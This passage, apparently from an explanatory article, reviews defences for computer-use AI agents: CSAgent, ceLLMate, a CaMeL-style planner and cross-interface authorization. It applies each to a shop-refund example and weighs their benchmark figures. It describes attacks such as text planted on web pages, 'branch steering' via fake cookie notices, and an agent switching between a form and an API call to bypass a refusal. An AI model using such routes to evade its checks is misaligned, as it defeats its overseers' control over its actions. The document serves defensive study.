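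5. For each function that is safe under certain conditions, the model predicts why a user might want it and writes rules for each purpose.

For example, if the user asked for a clean-up, the rules allow deleting a file only if it is in a temporary folder and old enough. If the user asked to delete a particular file, the request must have named it.

At run time, another model reads the user's request once and picks out the purpose and any relevant details, such as a recipient. When the agent tries to click at some coordinates, CSAgent looks up which element is there, finds the function behind it and applies the rules for that purpose. If a rule isn't met or is missing, CSAgent prompts the user or returns guidance so the agent can try something else. The rules rely on the user's request and on data from the system, which Gong and colleagues assume to be trustworthy, so text planted on a web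 page shouldn't change the decision.

In the shop, this would solve the problem of vague labels, because the handler behind a "Confirm" button would lead to the refund function. The rule would still need the refund amount from another source, since the click doesn't contain it.

Gong and colleagues tested CSAgent on three benchmarks, only one of which involves clicks.

| Benchmark | How the agent acts | Unwanted actions that got through | Added time |
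|---|---|---|---|
| AgentBench | Text commands | 0.11% | Under 5% |
| AgentDojo | Tool calls | 1.97% | 48.46% |
| AndroidWorld | A phone's screen | 1.21% | Under 5% |

They report that CSAgent blocked 99.36% of attacks, added 6.83% to the running time and reduced task completion by 9.33% on average. The first two figures look better than ordinary averages would. The 99.36% comes from a geometric mean of the shares of attacks that got through, and one very small share pulls that mean down. An ordinary average of the three benchmarks gives 98.9% blocked. The gap is larger for running time, because one benchmark slowed down by 48.46%. The ordinary average of the three must therefore be at least 16%, so 6.83% is presumably a geometric mean as well.

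The click results also don't come from live attacks. For AndroidWorld and AgentBench, Gong and colleagues paired user requests with actions that didn't fit them and counted how many CSAgent stopped. AgentDojo did use planted instructions, which succeeded 47.18% of the time against an unprotected agent. Under attack, the protected agent completed 35.48% of its own tasks, compared with 53.75% for the unprotected agent. Many of those tasks depended on emails or web pages, which CSAgent treated as untrusted, and the test ended a task at the first refusal. In practice, a user could have approved some of the refused actions.

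A model writes CSAgent's rules in advance, so that developers can correct them and every user gets the same ones. This avoids the variation that Gong and colleagues found when a model wrote rules for the same functions several times. But CSAgent's rules were also incomplete at first, and missed some unwanted actions in AgentBench and AndroidWorld. After one round of revision they blocked all of them, though this is weaker evidence if the revision was based on the same cases.

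The main obstacle is that CSAgent needs the application's source code. The owner may have it for the admin page but won't have it for the courier's app or the accounting program. There are also many policies to review. The apps in AndroidWorld needed about 150 each on average.

### Checking the requests that a browser sends

On a website, the gateway can check clicks without the source code. A click that changes something on the site's server has to send it a request, which usually identifies the action. Meng and colleagues built ceLLMate, a Chrome extension that intercepts these requests and allows or blocks each one. The same rule applies to a request whether the agent clicks, presses keys or finds another way to the page.

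The requests are in the site's own format, so somebody has to explain what they mean. Meng and colleagues propose that each site publish an "agent sitemap", which lists its security-relevant requests and gives each a name, such as PlaceOrder. The site's developers or another trusted party then write policies using those names. For each task, a model chooses the smallest set of policies that allows the task, and the user confirms the choice. The models they tested chose correctly for more than 94% of tasks.

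An agent sitemap is much like a list of declared operations, except that the gateway uses it and the agent doesn't. The agent still clicks, but the gateway receives a named action with arguments.

To enforce the 50-dollar limit on Amazon purchases, ceLLMate needs the total, which appears on the checkout page but not in the request that places the order. The extension therefore has to read the total from the page and store it. If the agent changes a quantity and orders before the page updates, the stored total is wrong, so ceLLMate slows the agent down to let each action finish before the next begins. The rule also needs a counter, because an agent could otherwise check out two carts at 49 dollars each.

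To test the enforcement, Meng and colleagues assumed the worst case, in which an attacker completely controls the agent. They wrote 12 scripts that attempted attacks on GitLab, a site for managing code, such as deleting a project or giving the attacker access to it. The user had asked only for a comment or an upvote, and ceLLMate blocked all 12 attacks. Loading a series of GitLab pages took 7.25% to 15% longer with ceLLMate, depending on the size of the sitemap, a small delay compared with the time an agent spends waiting for its model.

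All 12 attacks needed an action that the policy didn't allow. If the policy allows comments, ceLLMate doesn't check what they contain. An action that is missing from the sitemap may get no protection. Some sites also send changes over WebSockets, continuous connections whose messages are often in a private format that ceLLMate can't interpret. Meng and colleagues assume that the agent can't change the browser's settings or use its developer tools.

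They argue that this is more practical than waiting for sites to publish MCP tools, since most sites took about two decades to adopt encrypted connections. But their approach also needs a sitemap for each site, written either by the site or by someone who studies it and keeps up with its changes. The owner could have one written for the shop's admin page, where a single entry for refund requests would cover the "Refund" button. For the accounting program, there may be nothing to intercept, because a desktop program can save its changes straight to a file.

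### Planning the clicks before seeing the screen

A different defence stops planted text from reaching the part of the agent that decides what to do. CaMeL did this for tool calls by having one model write the program before another model read anything untrusted. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapted this approach to agents that click.

This is difficult because an agent normally looks at the screen before each click. In this design, the planning model never sees the screen. It writes a plan with branches for what might appear, such as closing a cookie notice if there is one. When the plan runs, a second model looks at the screen and supplies the information the plan needs, such as whether a login page is open or where the "Save" button is. Text planted on the page can affect what the second model reports, but it can't add a step to the plan.

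A plan for desktop software needed an average of 41.1 calls and 39.7 branches, compared with 4.9 calls and 3.7 branches for AgentDojo's typed tools. About half of a desktop plan consisted of fallbacks that a given run never used.

The loss in performance is considerable. Foerster and colleagues report that their system kept up to 57% of a frontier model's performance on OSWorld, but this counts a task as completed if any of five attempts succeeded. On the 109 tasks in that comparison, run with Claude Sonnet 4.5, the system completed 62 within five attempts and 31 on the first. An agent can't try a refund five times, though that may be fine for formatting a document. The choice of planning model affected performance most, so today's stronger models would probably do better.

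An attacker can still mislead the model that looks at the screen. In an attack that Foerster and colleagues call branch steering, an advertisement imitates a cookie notice. The plan includes a step for closing cookie notices, so the agent clicks on the advertisement and goes to the attacker's site. The researchers tried two defences, comparing the screenshot with the page's code and asking a second model to confirm the target, but some attacks got past each one.

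The paper's system omits CaMeL's policies on arguments because a click has no meaning that a policy could test, so the system can't enforce the 50-euro limit. The paper suggests adding a browser-level check such as ceLLMate, which doesn't depend on what the screen appears to show. This combination seems sensible because the plan would prevent unrelated actions and the browser-level check would enforce the limit.

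### One policy for every route

There may still be several ways to reach the shop's money, each with its own check or none. In their October 2026 paper on cross-interface authorization, Zhu and Wang describe how to apply one policy to all of them.

The first step is an inventory of routes. Zhu and Wang start from the system that makes the lasting change and work backwards to every button, command, API function, script and MCP tool that can trigger it. For refunds, the owner's inventory might begin like this:

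| Route to a refund | What the owner could do |
|---|---|
| `refund_order` | Keep it behind the gateway |
| "Refund" on the admin page | Deny it to the agent's account |
| Cancelling a paid order | Deny it, or declare an operation with the same limit |
| A script that calls the shop's API | Keep the API's key away from the agent |
| The payment company's website | Give the agent no login |

Zhu and Wang's design also lets a route stay open if it passes through the check. The system translates each action into a standard description with ten fields, including who is acting, the operation, the recipient and the quantity. A 40-euro refund gets the same description whether it starts as a form or as a call. The system applies the policy to that description, so an agent can't turn a refusal into an approval by switching between forms and calls.

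An approval is valid for only one route, because two routes can have different effects. For example, the admin page's form might return the item to stock by default, while `refund_order` doesn't. If the agent gets approval for the call and tries to use it for the form, the system cancels the approval and the agent has to apply again. Both requests carry the same job identifier, so the shop can't pay the refund twice.

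The second check, just before the money moves, covers the route as well as the order and the permissions. The system translates the action again, compares the result with what it approved and confirms that the inventory hasn't changed.

The policy can also depend on earlier actions taken through other routes. If the agent reads a confidential document on the screen and then tries to send its contents through an MCP tool, the system treats the two steps together as a disclosure.

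Zhu and Wang prove that this design keeps every effect within the policy, given nine assumptions. Here is what they would require in the shop:

| Assumption | In the shop |
|---|---|
| The inventory matches the real system | The owner has found every way to make a refund |
| The inventory's checker is sound | It rejects an inventory with an unchecked route |
| Translations are accurate | The description matches what the payment system will do |
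| Identity, time and current state come from reliable sources | The agent doesn't supply the order's status or its own permissions |
| Labels survive a change of interface | A customer's address stays confidential after the agent copies it |
| The policy ignores the interface | The 50-euro limit is the same for a form and a call |
| The final check and the effect happen together | Nobody can change the order between them |
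| Every effect leaves a matching receipt | A record of the refund exists even if the reply is lost |
| Nobody can forge the records | The agent can't make or alter an approval |

The first assumption is the hardest to meet, because the proof doesn't cover a route the owner has missed. Clicks are also hard to translate accurately. In Zhu and Wang's tests, an action on the screen arrived as a completed form with named fields rather than a pair of coordinates. A system like CSAgent or ceLLMate would have to produce that form first. Zhu and Wang also advise leaving free-form shell commands out of the system, since nobody can reliably translate an arbitrary script into a description of its effects.

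The design was tested on a reference model with 12 families of effects, such as deleting a document or granting access, and five interfaces for each, making 60 routes. With the full design, the model gave the intended result in all 1,732 scenarios. It did so in 33.3% of them with a check on only one interface, and in 83.1% with one shared policy across all interfaces. The cases that the shared policy got wrong needed approvals tied to a route, the second check or the memory of earlier actions.

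These percentages depend on how many scenarios of each kind Zhu and Wang chose to include, so they don't predict how often a real agent would get past a weaker check. The test involved no deployed product. Zhu and Wang also keep the implementation, the scenarios and the results private, so other researchers can't repeat the test. They did publish the proofs, and anyone can use the idea of a route inventory without their software.

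An inventory also goes out of date. If an update to the admin software adds a button for refunding several orders at once, the owner's table no longer lists every route. Zhu and Wang require a new version of the inventory after every such change, and the new version cancels all outstanding approvals. But someone has to notice the button first. If the agent's account has no permission to make refunds, the new button should fail for the agent even before anyone notices it.
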